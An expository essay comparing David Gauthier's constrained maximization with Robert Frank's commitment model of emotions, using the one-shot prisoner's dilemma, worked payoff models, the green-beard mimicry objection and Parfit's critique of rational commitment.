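# Robert Frank's commitment model and David Gauthier's constrained maximization compared

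## The one-shot prisoner's dilemma and Gauthier's constrained maximization

Constrained maximization and the commitment model are two theories from the 1980s that try to explain how a person who keeps faith with others, even at some sacrifice, can end up better off than a person who never does. The philosopher David Gauthier proposed constrained maximization in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), as part of an attempt to derive morality from self-interested choice. The economist Robert Frank proposed the commitment model in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), which explains emotions such as guilt and anger as devices that hold people to acts they would otherwise shirk. Both men intend their claim to cover a single encounter, after which nobody can return a favour or take revenge.

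Gauthier (2008), in *Zakaj kontraktarizem?*, the Slovene version of an essay from 1991, illustrates the difficulty with two neighbouring farmers, Jones and Smith, who are neither friends nor enemies. Each would do better with the other's help at harvest than alone. Jones's crop ripens next week, Smith's two weeks later. Once his own crop is in, Jones will sell the farm and retire to Florida, where he is unlikely to meet Smith or anyone else from the district again. He would gladly promise to return Smith's help. But both men can see that he will then gain nothing by helping, since he doesn't care about Smith and his local reputation will no longer matter to him. So Smith stays at home, and each man harvests alone. Jones would be better off if he could make the promise and then keep it.

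Jones has a commitment problem. He would benefit now from being bound to a later act, even though that act will be against his interest when the time comes. Anything that binds him to it is a commitment device. A contract with a stiff penalty would work if he and Smith had a court to enforce it. Frank proposes that an emotion can also serve as a commitment device.

The farmers' predicament is in essence a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a single encounter in which each of two parties does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The farmers act in turn, while in the standard game neither party sees the other's choice before making their own, but the problem is the same. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the party choosing the row.

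| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **Defect** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

Defecting adds 2 to a party's payoff whatever the other party does, but if both defect they get 2 each instead of the 4 each they would get by cooperating. The numbers are material payoffs, meaning gains in money, goods or reproductive success, leaving aside how the parties feel about the act. Gauthier works with utility, a measure of preference, but the two measures can coincide for people who take no interest in each other. He sets the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0, which turns 6, 4, 2 and 0 into 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

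Kuhn (2016), in *Gauthier and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, writes that Gauthier used the dilemma in an early essay to model how morality can have seemingly contradictory properties, but treated it in his 1986 book as a direct problem for the view that moral behaviour is rational for the individual. Kuhn adds that authorities on game theory have since disputed whether the dilemma is the right tool for moral theory.

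Frank and Gauthier answer the dilemma with the same three-step argument. First, opportunists miss good bargains because people who can foresee their conduct decline to deal with them, as Smith declines to deal with Jones. Second, a disposition to cooperate, meaning a settled tendency to cooperate across a whole class of situations, gives a person access to those bargains. Third, this works only if others can detect the disposition, since a trustworthy Jones would still harvest alone if Smith could not tell him from an opportunist.

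Gauthier uses the idea to answer the "Foole", a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) who grants that it can be rational to make an agreement but sees no reason to keep it once he would gain more by breaking it. Gauthier argues that the Foole overlooks that people will enter demanding agreements only with those who are ready to keep them, so someone known to keep promises only when it benefits him will be offered only agreements that he benefits from keeping. The Foole therefore also misses that people more strictly disposed to keep agreements can expect to do better overall, even though they pass up some gains.

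### Two kinds of maximizer

The Foole is what Gauthier calls a straightforward maximizer, an agent who always takes the act with the best expected result for himself, given what he expects others to do. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those she expects to cooperate, if she gains from the joint result, and otherwise maximizes straightforwardly. (The pronouns follow Gauthier's habit and help to keep the two apart.)

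Straightforward and constrained maximizers differ in what they choose between. Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, explains this using Gauthier's distinction between individual and joint strategies. An individual strategy ranges over one person's possible actions, while a joint strategy ranges over outcomes for the whole group, as when hunters agree on who will do what so that the hunt succeeds. The straightforward maximizer treats the other hunters' behaviour as given and looks for his best reply. The constrained maximizer is willing to carry out her part of the common plan even when another act would serve her better at that moment.

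A constrained maximizer need not be an altruist, because her preferences need not refer to anyone else's welfare. Gauthier insists that his argument rests on the structure of interaction, whatever people want. She is also not investing in her reputation. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, stresses that constrained maximization differs from complying regularly to win trust for future use. If Jones were a constrained maximizer, he would help with Smith's harvest even after selling his own crop and packing to leave for Florida.

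A constrained maximizer cooperates only if she expects to do better than she would if nobody cooperated. It isn't enough that a plan would work well if everybody followed it. With people she believes are straightforward maximizers, she defects and gets 2 rather than the 0 she would get by cooperating.

She also has to be choosy about terms. Suppose a partner proposes a lottery in which she always cooperates and he cooperates 55 per cent of the time. With the payoffs above, she would expect 2.2 and he would expect 4.9. Her 2.2 is still more than the 2 she would get from mutual defection, so an agent whom Gauthier calls broadly compliant would accept, since she agrees to any joint plan that leaves her a little better off. Esmaeili reports that Gauthier thinks such a person loses out, because others who know her character will offer her very little. His constrained maximizer is narrowly compliant,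 which means she cooperates on terms that are close to fair and leave almost no joint gain unused. In the symmetrical game above, those terms are 4 each.

### From transparent to translucent agents

To explain why someone who cares only about her own results would become a constrained maximizer, Gauthier compares two calculations. Suppose that half the population consists of constrained maximizers. A straightforward maximizer gets 6 from each constrained partner by defecting and 2 from everyone else, an average of 4. A constrained maximizer gets 4 from her own kind and 2 from the rest, an average of 3. Straightforward maximizers seem to do better, and would at any mix that included some constrained maximizers.

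Gauthier rejects this calculation because it supposes that a person can be a straightforward maximizer while his partners go on treating him as if he were not. It also assumes that the constrained maximizer can protect herself against defectors, but that no one who meets the straightforward maximizer can do the same. If agents are transparent, so that others can read their dispositions with certainty, constrained maximizers will defect on him every time. He then gets 2 in every encounter, while the constrained maximizer still averages 3.

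That result assumes transparent agents, and real people are not transparent. As Uzan-Milofsky recounts, Derek Parfit noticed that an early version of the argument, in Gauthier's paper "Reason and Maximization", tacitly assumed transparency, and Gauthier responded by weakening the assumption. Parfit (2001) grants that being trustworthy would serve us better than being openly self-interested, since others would then admit us to their agreements. But it would serve us better still to appear trustworthy while remaining prudent, and to break our promises whenever that benefited us. Such a mimic, a defector who shows the signs of a cooperator, gets the payoff of 6 that the transparent case rules out.

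Gauthier replies that people are too translucent to carry off the deceit reliably. Translucent agents fall between transparent agents and opaque ones, whose dispositions others cannot read at all. Others can judge a translucent agent's disposition better than by guessing, but they make errors. Once errors are possible, whether constrained maximization wins depends on how large the errors are and on who is around to exploit them.

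### When constrained maximization pays

Gauthier's condition uses three probabilities, which Esmaeili sets out with the steps between them. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, and so the chance that a randomly chosen partner is one. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognize each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that, when a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward maximizer, she fails to recognize him while he recognizes and exploits her. Both p and q are conditional on which types have met. Let u″ be the value of mutual cooperation and u′ the value of mutual defection.

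Both types start from u′, the result when nobody manages either to cooperate or to exploit. A constrained maximizer meets her own kind with probability r and succeeds in cooperating with probability p, and that lifts her from u′ to u″. With probability (1 − r)q she meets a straightforward maximizer who exploits her, and she drops from u′ to 0. Her expected result is therefore

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

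A straightforward maximizer improves on u′ only by finding a victim. With probability rq he rises from u′ to 1, so he expects

u′ + rq(1 − u′).

Set the first expression above the second, cancel u′, and divide by q and by r(u″ − u′). Constrained maximization pays if

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

The first term on the right is the ratio of the gain from exploiting someone to the gain from cooperating. The second term grows as constrained maximizers become scarce, because each of them meets more potential exploiters and fewer potential partners. With u″ = 2/3 and u′ = 1/3, the right-hand side simplifies to 1 + 1/r. If half the population are constrained maximizers (r = 1/2), p must be more than three times q.

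If r = 1/2, p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, the constrained maximizer gets 0.333, plus 0.1 from cooperation, minus about 0.017 from exploitation, for a total of about 0.417. The straightforward maximizer gets 0.333 plus 0.033, or about 0.367. On the original scale, these totals are 2.5 and 2.2. If only q changes, rising to 0.3, the constrained maximizer's total falls to about 0.383 and the straightforward maximizer's rises to about 0.433, or 2.3 and 2.6 on the original scale. The two break even when q is 0.2.

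The share of constrained maximizers, r, matters as much as people's skill at recognizing each other's dispositions. At r = 0.1 the ratio p/q must exceed 11, and at r = 0.01 it must exceed 101, so a few constrained maximizers among straightforward maximizers would need to be nearly transparent. The ratio must exceed 2 however common constrained maximizers are, so if p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, constrained maximization is not the better choice in any population. Gauthier therefore claims success for constrained maximization only where a significant proportion of people are constrained maximizers who can identify one another reasonably well and avoid mistaking straightforward maximizers for their own kind.

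The formula leaves out the possibility that one constrained maximizer may mistake another for an opportunist and defect while the other cooperates. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds this possibility to the model and also examines the limits on the values of p and q. With the payoffs used here, the omission weakens Gauthier's case, because one of the pair gets 6 and the other 0, an average of 3, while his formula gives each only 2.

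Responding to an opportunist is harder than spotting one. In a two-person encounter, a constrained maximizer can defect, but Uzan-Milofsky points out that many cooperative arrangements can't be divided into pairs. Suppose a group of athletes agree not to take steroids, and one of them comes to suspect a single rival of cheating. He can't take steroids against that rival and stay clean against everyone else, so he may well decide that one suspected cheat is reason enough to take them. Roads and lighthouses raise a related difficulty because excluding people who don't pay costs money. If constrained maximizers need an expensive system of exclusion, Gauthier has not obviously improved on Hobbes, who left enforcement to a sovereign.

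The worry is fair, but excluding free riders is not always necessary. Sobel (1987), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes a three-person dilemma, with its own payoffs, in which one party is sure to defect. If the other two, Row and Column, cooperate, Row can expect 3; if all three defect, Row gets 2. If Row became a straightforward maximizer, Column would anticipate this, see that cooperating alone would yield only 1, and defect too. So Row does better as a constrained maximizer, even though the free rider still benefits. This holds only if one defector does limited damage to the group and Column can recognize Row's disposition.

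### What the argument takes for granted

Gauthier's inequality ranks two dispositions for someone who can choose between them. He has her treat everyone else's disposition as fixed and choose the best one for herself. Sobel asks what happens to this method if she thinks others' dispositions are not independent of her own. Franssen takes a similar point further, saying that the argument can be read as applying only to a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers, not to a population in which everyone reasons as she does.

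Which disposition is better for a newcomer depends on the population she joins. With the earlier values of p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, a newcomer among constrained maximizers expects about 0.533 if she becomes one and 0.4 if she doesn't. Among straightforward maximizers, she expects 0.3 if she practices constraint and about 0.333 if she doesn't. Gauthier argues that a population of constrained maximizers would be rationally stable, and in this example it is. But a population of straightforward maximizers is also stable, and the inequality doesn't determine which population will form when everyone chooses at once.

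There is also the matter of whether a person can choose a disposition at all, in the way one chooses an act. Jones may see perfectly well that he would profit from being a man of his word and still find, with his crop in and Florida waiting, that he isn't one. Uzan-Milofsky doubts that calculation alone can bring about the change in a person that Gauthier needs. (He needs something more contested as well, that acting on a rational disposition is itself rational when the moment comes.)

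The other assumption is that real people are translucent enough. In passages that Esmaeili quotes, Gauthier holds that people ought to cultivate the ability to detect sincerity. If constraint looks irrational to those who never developed this ability, he thinks they were irrational to neglect it. Cultivating it is sensible if it can be learned and mimics don't improve just as fast. Uzan-Milofsky objects that Gauthier details what translucency would contribute to the argument but says little about whether it exists or how it develops, and *David Gauthiers kontraktualistische Moralbegründung* lists the assumption among the theory's defects as overly optimistic. The inequality does at least determine how much translucency would be enough. In an evenly mixed population with the payoffs above, a constrained maximizer must be more than three times as likely to cooperate successfully when she meets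 another constrained maximizer as to be exploited when she meets an opportunist. Only observation of actual people could show whether this condition holds.

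## Frank's account of emotions as commitment devices

Gauthier's argument depends on people having dispositions that others can detect, but he says little about what they would be detecting. Frank proposes that they detect emotions. Guilt keeps a person to a promise, and it also shows in the face and voice, so others can tell in advance that the person will keep the promise.

The idea comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and conflict. In 1960 Schelling described a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to let his victim go. The victim gladly promises not to go to the police, but both men know that he will have no reason to keep quiet once he is free, so the kidnapper reluctantly kills him. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to a crime or, if he has none to confess, to commit one in front of the kidnapper, who can then expose him if he talks. *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか*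 (鵜野, 2021), a Japanese review of Frank's first paper on the subject, recounts that Frank takes up this story and remarks that the remedy is hardly practical. The victim would not need it if the kidnapper could tell that he would feel terrible about breaking his word. Another economist, Jack Hirshleifer, had already argued in 1984 that emotions guarantee threats and promises.

Economists usually take people's tastes as given and work out what they will do. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, tries to explain the tastes themselves by asking which ones would best serve a person's material interests. He has to account for odd conduct, such as travellers tipping waitresses they will never see again, families carrying on feuds that ruin them, and people turning down profitable deals because the terms strike them as unfair. His leading example is the blush.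 It may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as a blusher can be a great advantage in situations that require trust.

### The two jobs of an emotion

In the 1988 book, Frank imagines a gifted cook and a shrewd manager who are thinking of opening a restaurant together. They could do far better together than either could alone. But the cook could take kickbacks from the suppliers and the manager could doctor the accounts without anyone detecting it, so neither the law nor concern for reputation can hold them to their agreement. The partners face the same dilemma as the farmers, with the same payoffs.

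A conscience first helps people resist temptation. A cook offered a kickback can have it today, while most of the rewards of honesty come later, and people give too much weight to what is near. Guilt imposes part of the penalty for cheating immediately. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, asks why evolution would produce such a roundabout device when it could have made people better at foresight. Frank answers that evolution modifies what is already there. If a strong preference for the present was useful in most of our ancestors' dealings, a feeling that overrode it in some of them may have been an easier change than a general ability to calculate long-term consequences.

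The second job of emotions is to let others choose their partners. Announcing that she has a conscience would not help the cook, since a crook would say the same. But emotions also show in posture, the pitch and timbre of the voice, the eyes and the muscles of the face, and people control many of these signs poorly or not at all. If the manager can read them, he can pick a cook who will feel bad about cheating him. Frank thinks emotions first helped people control their own impulses and happened to have outward effects. Natural selection could refine these effects as signals only after other people had learned what they meant. This order would explain how the signals began, even though a blush would have been useless as a sign of honesty before anyone could interpret it.

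Anger can make threats credible, just as guilt can make promises credible. Frank's 1987 paper gives the example of a wolf that stands its ground against an intruder. The fight may injure it badly, and a wolf that weighed each encounter on its merits would often back off. But if intruders can tell that this wolf prefers fighting to retreat, they will mostly leave it alone, and it will do better than a more prudent animal. Anger can protect a person in the same way. Punishing a cheat may lose the victim more than it recovers, so a calm victim would let the matter drop, and a cheat who foresees this has nothing to fear. But a cheat has reason to fear a victim whose temper will drive them to retaliate even at a loss. When such a temper fails to deter others, it can harm the person who has it, as the feuding families show.

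### How many cooperators survive

Frank's model contains cooperators, who have the emotion and show it, and defectors, who lack it. Whichever type earns more in material terms becomes more common, and Frank doesn't claim that everyone will end up honest. Suppose that scrutinizing possible partners always reveals whether they are cooperators, but lowers the scrutinizer's payoff by 1. With the payoffs used for the farmers, a cooperator who scrutinizes finds another cooperator and gets 4 − 1 = 3. If she instead takes a partner at random, she gets 4 with probability h, the share of cooperators in the population, and otherwise 0, so she expects 4h. She therefore does better by scrutinizing when 4h is less than 3, which means when h is below 3/4.

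Defectors do badly when cooperators scrutinize potential partners, because they can then pair only with each other and get 2 each. When cooperators stop scrutinizing, a defector gets 6 from each cooperator he meets and 2 from each fellow defector, an average of 2 + 4h, where h is the share of cooperators in the population.

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator who scrutinizes | Cooperator who does not | Defector, if cooperators do what pays them best |
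|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 95% | 3 | 3.8 | 5.8 |

Cooperators earn more and multiply when they make up less than 75 per cent of the population, and defectors do when the share of cooperators is higher. The population therefore settles at about 75 per cent cooperators, with some fluctuation. Around that point, defectors get 2 when cooperators are scrutinizing and about 5 when they aren't, so they match the cooperators' payoff of 3 only if cooperators skip scrutiny about a third of the time. If scrutiny costs c, the share of cooperators settles at h = 1 − c/4, so free scrutiny would leave no defectors. If scrutiny costs more than 2, it isn't worth doing, and the cooperators die out.

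Scrutiny is less reliable in the 1987 paper. There each person gives off a signal with a fixed part, which is higher for cooperators, and a random part. The two groups' signals overlap, so a middling signal could come from either. In the version that 鵜野 works through, defectors' signals run from 0 to 4 and cooperators' from 1 to 5, each bunched around the middle of its range. Only a signal above 4 proves that someone is a cooperator, and about 14 per cent of cooperators give one. For the rest, a partner has to combine the signal with the make-up of the population:

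Pr(cooperator | S) = h·f_C(S) / [h·f_C(S) + (1 − h)·f_D(S)],

where f_C(S) and f_D(S) measure how common signal S is among cooperators and defectors. A signal of 3 means a 44 per cent chance of a cooperator if 30 per cent of the population are cooperators, and an 81 per cent chance if 70 per cent are.

Everyone wants the partner with the best signal, so people pair off in order, from the highest signal down, and each ends up with someone whose signal is about as good as their own. A pair can attempt the full venture or settle for a limited one, in which each can watch the other and both get 2. With the payoffs used here, and ignoring the cost of scrutiny, a cooperator will risk the full venture if the chance that her partner is a cooperator is at least one half.

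When cooperators are very rare, those with signals above 4 can still recognize each other and get 4, while everyone else takes the safe payoff of 2, so cooperators increase. If defectors are very rare, cooperators trust almost anyone and the few defectors get close to 6, so defectors increase. The population therefore settles in between, and 鵜野 puts the balance at between 50 and 60 per cent cooperators when scrutiny lowers a cooperator's payoff by 0.5. Cooperators would stop scrutinizing partners altogether only at 87.5 per cent, the share at which the simple formula, 1 − 0.5/4, predicts the population will settle. The population never reaches that share because signals overlap, so some defectors pass as cooperators even under scrutiny. On these figures both types average less than 3, which is closer to the 2 they could get without trusting anybody than to the 4 from an honest partnership.

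The cost of scrutiny also has opposite effects in the two versions. In the simple version, it allows defectors to survive. When signals overlap, it raises the share of cooperators, because people who must pay to scrutinize do so only for partners with better signals, which excludes proportionally more defectors than cooperators.

### Gauthier's tipping point and Frank's mix

In Frank's model each type gains when it is rare, so neither disappears. Gauthier is concerned with what a person should choose, but if his types spread according to their payoffs, as Frank's do, his inequality would produce a tipping point instead. With the payoffs used here, constrained maximization is the better choice when p/q exceeds 1 + 1/r, or equivalently when r exceeds q/(p − q). If p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, the threshold is 0.2. A population with fewer than a fifth constrained maximizers would lose them all, and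 one with more than a fifth would end up with nobody else.

The main reason is that Gauthier holds p and q fixed. His constrained maximizers are equally vigilant however many of the people around them are also constrained maximizers, so a larger share of them can only help. Frank's cooperators stop scrutinizing others when defectors are rare. In the simple version of his model, cooperators are never exploited while they make up less than 75 per cent of the population, but above that share a cooperator who meets a defector is certain to lose. Setting both p and q to 1 in Gauthier's formulas gives 4r for the constrained maximizer and 2 + 4r for the opportunist, the same payoffs as in Frank's model once scrutiny has stopped.

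Frank's cooperators can also look for one another, while Gauthier's have to deal with whomever they meet. Suppose that chance assigns partners and a cooperator can only check the one she is given, at cost c. She gets 4 with a cooperator and, by protecting herself, 2 with a defector, so if h is the share of cooperators, she expects 2 + 2h − c. This beats the defector's 2 only if h is above c/2, and it beats blind trust only if h is below 1 − c/2. With a cost of 0.5, the population has a tipping point at 25 per cent and a stable mix at 75 per cent. With a cost of 1, the two points meet at 50 per cent, and cooperators can't persist at any level. Frank's 75 per cent therefore depends on people's freedom to choose their partners as well as on their ability to recognize cooperators.

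When cooperators are rare in the 1987 model, they also need signals that defectors can't match. Suppose the best signal were only ten times as common among cooperators as among defectors. If cooperators made up 1 per cent of the population, a person who gave that signal would still be a defector about nine times in ten. No cooperator would take the risk, and cooperation would never get started.

### Mimics and green beards

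The most serious objection to Frank is that natural selection should produce defectors who show the signs of a cooperator. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its bearers a visible mark, the ability to recognize the mark, and a tendency to help others who have it. Richard Dawkins later used a green beard as an example of the mark. Such a gene could spread, but it would be vulnerable to a mutant that kept the beard and dropped the helping. The biologists Andy Gardner and Stuart West object that Frank's model depends on a green beard without acknowledging it. The model includes cooperators with good signs and defectors with poor ones, but leaves out defectors with good signs. Among cooperators who scrutinize, such a defector would get 6 each time while they got 3. As these defectors multiplied, the signs would no longer identify cooperators, and the cooperators would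 die out.

Frank allows for imitation. The overlap between cooperators' and defectors' signals represents defectors' efforts to look honest, and he compares defectors to the viceroy butterfly, which gains protection by resembling the poisonous monarch. (Biologists have since found that the viceroy tastes bad too, but there are other mimics.) In his view, the two butterflies coexist because the viceroy's copy is imperfect and telling them apart would take predators too much effort. But his model fixes the amount of overlap in advance. A defector who looks slightly more honest than other defectors gets better partners, so selection should keep improving defectors' signals until they match those of cooperators, and Frank needs to explain why it would stop before then.

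Frank (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, accepts that his view is related to the green-beard hypothesis. He also holds that economists may add a taste to their models only if they can plausibly show that it doesn't handicap people in competition for resources. Guilt fails that test if it is easy to mimic. Frank argues that it is hard to mimic because its signs come from the emotion itself and from muscles and glands that people don't control at will. He adds that if people could readily fake these signs, others would have stopped relying on them long ago. Collins is not fully persuaded, since many psychopaths appear trustworthy. He suggests that cheats may stay rare because people find them out and their reputations suffer. That may well be true, but the explanation would then depend on repeated dealings, and Frank needs one that works for single encounters. People's reliance on a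 sign today also doesn't show that it will stay reliable, since mimics may still be getting better at faking it.

The philosophers Joseph Heath and Catherine Rioux make the objection harder to meet. Mimics could descend from cooperators and lose the tendency to cooperate while keeping the honest face they inherited, so they need not evolve an imitation of honesty from scratch. A trait is easier to lose through evolution than to gain, so the difficulty of faking a blush does not protect cooperators from such mimics.

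Defenders of Frank answer this with the "red-beard" explanation, which holds that evolution selected for an emotion that causes both the cooperative behaviour and the outward sign. A mutation that stops someone from cooperating does so by damaging the emotion, so the sign disappears too. The sign is then what biologists call an index, a signal that is reliable because the quality it indicates physically produces it, rather than because it is burdensome to produce or because others punish liars. A mutant would not gain by losing the emotion and its effects, since people with the emotion earn more than people without it. Critics can answer that the brain might produce the sign and the behaviour through separate mechanisms, one of which could change without the other. Defenders can reply that evolution usually builds new mechanisms out of old ones, so the two probably share parts.

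This answers Heath and Rioux if every route from genes to cooperation runs through the emotion. But the emotion still has to move the person to act, and that link can weaken even if the emotion doesn't. Most people have felt and shown real sympathy for somebody, then done nothing. A mutant with warm feelings and a weak will would look honest and still take the kickback. Frank needs such people to be rare, which is an empirical question. Shared machinery makes their rarity more likely but doesn't establish it. The laboratory evidence in *Altruists with Green Beards* (Fehr and Fischbacher 2005) is discouraging on this point, because selfish players still earned more than those who cooperated conditionally, even though people predicted each other's choices better than chance.

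Another possibility is a signal that anyone can send but only sincere people gain from sending. Quillien (2020), in *Evolution of conditional and unconditional commitment*, models two partners who can each stay in a joint project or leave for an alternative. The project is worth between 0 and 1 to each partner, and neither knows its value to the other. If the alternative is worth more than 1/4, every partnership collapses, because each partner suspects the other may leave, which makes leaving more attractive to both. Gifts can prevent this. If giving one reduces the giver's payoff by 0.04, partnerships can survive until the alternative is worth 0.6. The gifts are a reliable signal because someone who plans to leave gets the same payoff whatever his partner does, so he would gain nothing by giving one.

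That works for desertion, but it wouldn't help the restaurant partners. A dishonest cook wants to stay and have the manager trust her. His trust raises her payoff from 2 to 6, but an honest cook's only from 2 to 4, so she would pay more for a convincing gift than the honest cook would. In a single prisoner's dilemma, Frank still needs signs that defectors find harder to produce than cooperators do.

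### Trust and ultimatum games

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, defend Frank in a different way. They think research on the evolution of cooperation has focused too much on the prisoner's dilemma, and that games in which one player moves after the other are a better guide to human morality. In the trust game, the first player decides whether to invest in the second, who then decides whether to give anything back. The farmers were playing a version of this game. Jones would gain from being visibly committed even if he couldn't choose his partners, because his commitment would change how his existing neighbour treats him.

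In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or refuses, in which case neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money would accept any offer above zero, yet people often reject low offers. The usual explanations of cooperation are that people meet repeatedly, live among relatives, or choose cooperative partners. Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that models built on prisoner's dilemmas, especially those that rely on relatedness, explain why people give something up to help others. But rejecting an offer helps nobody, since it leaves both players poorer. It makes sense as part of a commitment, because a first player who expects a low offer to be refused will make a better one.

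Commitment theory therefore predicts vengefulness along with honesty, which is closer to how people are. It would also explain why people care so much about sincerity, and about whether someone would have helped them even if the occasion never arose. Akdeniz and van Veelen add that human hunter-gatherers are about as closely related to their group members as chimpanzees and gorillas are, and don't interact more repeatedly, so neither relatedness nor repetition easily explains why humans cooperate so much more. But humans make their living by planning ahead and working together, which creates many more occasions for one party to let the other down after the other has done their share.

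A sceptic could reply that nearly all human dealings used to be repeated, and that people in one-shot experiments are following habits that served them elsewhere. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that experimental subjects adjust their behaviour to the probability of meeting again, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they can't tell one-shot from repeated encounters. They add that even close neighbours may rarely have the chance to do each other a large favour or serious harm. High-stakes dealings may therefore resemble single encounters more often than the number of meetings suggests.

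Akdeniz and van Veelen's case makes it more plausible that commitment shaped human emotions, and it widens the range of behaviour that Frank's theory can explain. It doesn't remove the problem of mimics, since they treat knowing who is committed as a precondition for commitment to evolve.

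## Whether keeping a commitment is rational, or only explained by evolution

Suppose Smith has helped with the harvest, and Jones, about to leave for Florida, has to decide whether to help in return. Gauthier holds that if Jones is a constrained maximizer, helping is rational for him, even though he wants exactly what an opportunist in his place would want. Frank explains why Jones might help without claiming that he ought to. Natural selection or his upbringing gave Jones a conscience, and he would feel terrible about not helping Smith. Helping doesn't serve Jones's material interest, and he needn't think it does.

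### How guilt changes the game

Guilt solves Jones's problem by changing what he wants. With the payoffs used so far, a person who defects on a cooperator gets 6 instead of 4. If the guilt is as bad for him as losing g units, defecting is worth 6 − g, which is less than 4 if g is more than 2. The table below shows how two people would value the outcomes if each felt guilt as bad as losing 3 units about betraying a cooperator, but none about defecting on a defector.

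| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each now does best by cooperating if the other cooperates, and by defecting if the other defects. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each party will cooperate given enough assurance that the other will. The chance that the other cooperates must be greater than 2/g, where g is the number of units guilt is worth. That is two-thirds if g is 3 and one-half if g is 4. Guilt does not change the material payoffs. Jones still ends up with 4 units of money or goods when he could have had 6, and in Frank's model these material results determine whether consciences spread.

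A review of Frank's book in The New York Review of Books gives an example of a feeling that is part of what a person wants. During apartheid, a shopper might refuse a cheap South African melon even after hearing a convincing argument that a boycott would achieve nothing. She may simply not want a melon produced under such unjust conditions, and explaining her choice doesn't require a new theory of rationality.

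Gauthier can't use this solution. A Jones with a conscience is a straightforward maximizer who happens to dislike cheating, and his example gives an opportunist without that dislike no reason to do the same. Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) dismisses as a "dodge" any attempt to change the situation so that helping has the best consequences. He says such changes would almost certainly be more burdensome than a simple, sincere assurance. He also says they avoid the real difficulty, which is that people who take their reasons directly from their own aims sometimes serve those aims less well. Duncan MacIntosh's *Preference's Progress* (1991) explores the approach Gauthier rejects, in which agents rationally change their own preferences and so would deliberately give themselves what Frank thinks evolution gave us by accident.

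The two solutions differ if Jones can buy a pill that removes guilt. If his guilt is only a pain that he wants to avoid, he should take the pill as soon as Smith has gone home, and keep the 6. If he cares about keeping faith with Smith, he won't want the pill. Frank's solution therefore requires feelings that people can't easily remove, or that make them care about the other person, while Gauthier's requires Jones to see sufficient reason to help even if he feels nothing.

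### Parfit's threat-ignorer

Gauthier's case depends on the inference that if it was rational for Jones to become a constrained maximizer, it is rational for him to act like one when the time comes. Parfit rejects this inference in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, arguing that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition and irrational to act on it.

Derek Parfit's test case has two people on a desert island who can read each other's dispositions perfectly. One has become disposed to carry out his threats, and hopes to enslave the other by regularly threatening to explode a bomb. The victim's only defence is to become someone who ignores threats, so that threatening him is pointless, and he succeeds. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bully threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If acting on a disposition is rational whenever it was rational to acquire it,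 the victim should refuse, even though the bomb will then kill them both.

Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion. He later required that a person still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better, and the bully's lapse removes that reason. Parfit then changed the story so that being a threat-ignorer had already saved the man's life. The disposition has now been good for him overall, but it still seems absurd to die over a coconut, especially if a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Gauthier could retreat again and require that the disposition benefit the person at the time he acts on it. But this would excuse Jones from keeping his commitment. Being trustworthy benefited Jones while Smith was deciding whether to help. Once the crop is in, Jones would do better to lose the disposition, at least until he gets to Florida.

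Parfit also denies that a theory of rationality becomes true because people would benefit from believing it. Jones might do better if he believed that keeping promises is always rational. This benefit would give him a practical reason to acquire the belief, but it would not be evidence that the belief is true. Gauthier imagines a demon who rewards people for holding certain beliefs about rationality, and he agrees that the beliefs could still be false.

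None of this shows that Jones would do better as an opportunist. Parfit thinks a self-interested person should become trustworthy if he can and if it would benefit him. He disputes only whether keeping the promise will then be rational. Gauthier can't concede that keeping it might be irrational, because he is trying to answer the Foole, who asks why he should keep an agreement after the other party has done their share.

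### Gauthier's reply

Parfit first published his objection in 1984, and in 1994 Gauthier replied to an imaginary objector who, he notes, might be Parfit. The objector advises Jones to convince himself, falsely, that he will have sufficient reason to help. Gauthier thinks this advice judges deliberation by too few of its effects. A way of deliberating leads to certain acts, but it also makes other acts possible. If Jones always asks what will serve him best from now on, he knows he won't help Smith, so he can't sincerely assure Smith that he will. If he treats a sincere assurance as settling what he will do, he can give one, and he ends up with 4 instead of 2. Gauthier concludes that this is the rational way to deliberate and that the acts it leads to are rational, even when another act would serve Jones better at that moment. Jones would get 6 by giving a sincere assurance and then breaking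 it, but he can't plan to do this, because the plan would make the assurance insincere.

This also lets Gauthier answer the point about useful but false beliefs. A belief's truth doesn't depend on how anyone reasons, so a belief can benefit a person and still be false. Gauthier denies that acts must meet a similar independent standard. In his view, whether an act is rational depends on whether good deliberation would select it, and good deliberation is whatever best serves the person's aim. He admits that the objector's view is formally consistent, but objects that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating when an alternative account is available.

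For Gauthier, keeping an assurance is rational only if it leaves the person better off than if she had given none. Someone who promises to meet a friend "come what may", forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for a vital interview, may break her promise. But a buyer who offers $100 for an object the seller would have sold for $50 has to pay, provided the object is worth at least $100 to her. If she paid only when she still thought her offer was the best she could have made, sellers would be foolish to deal with her.

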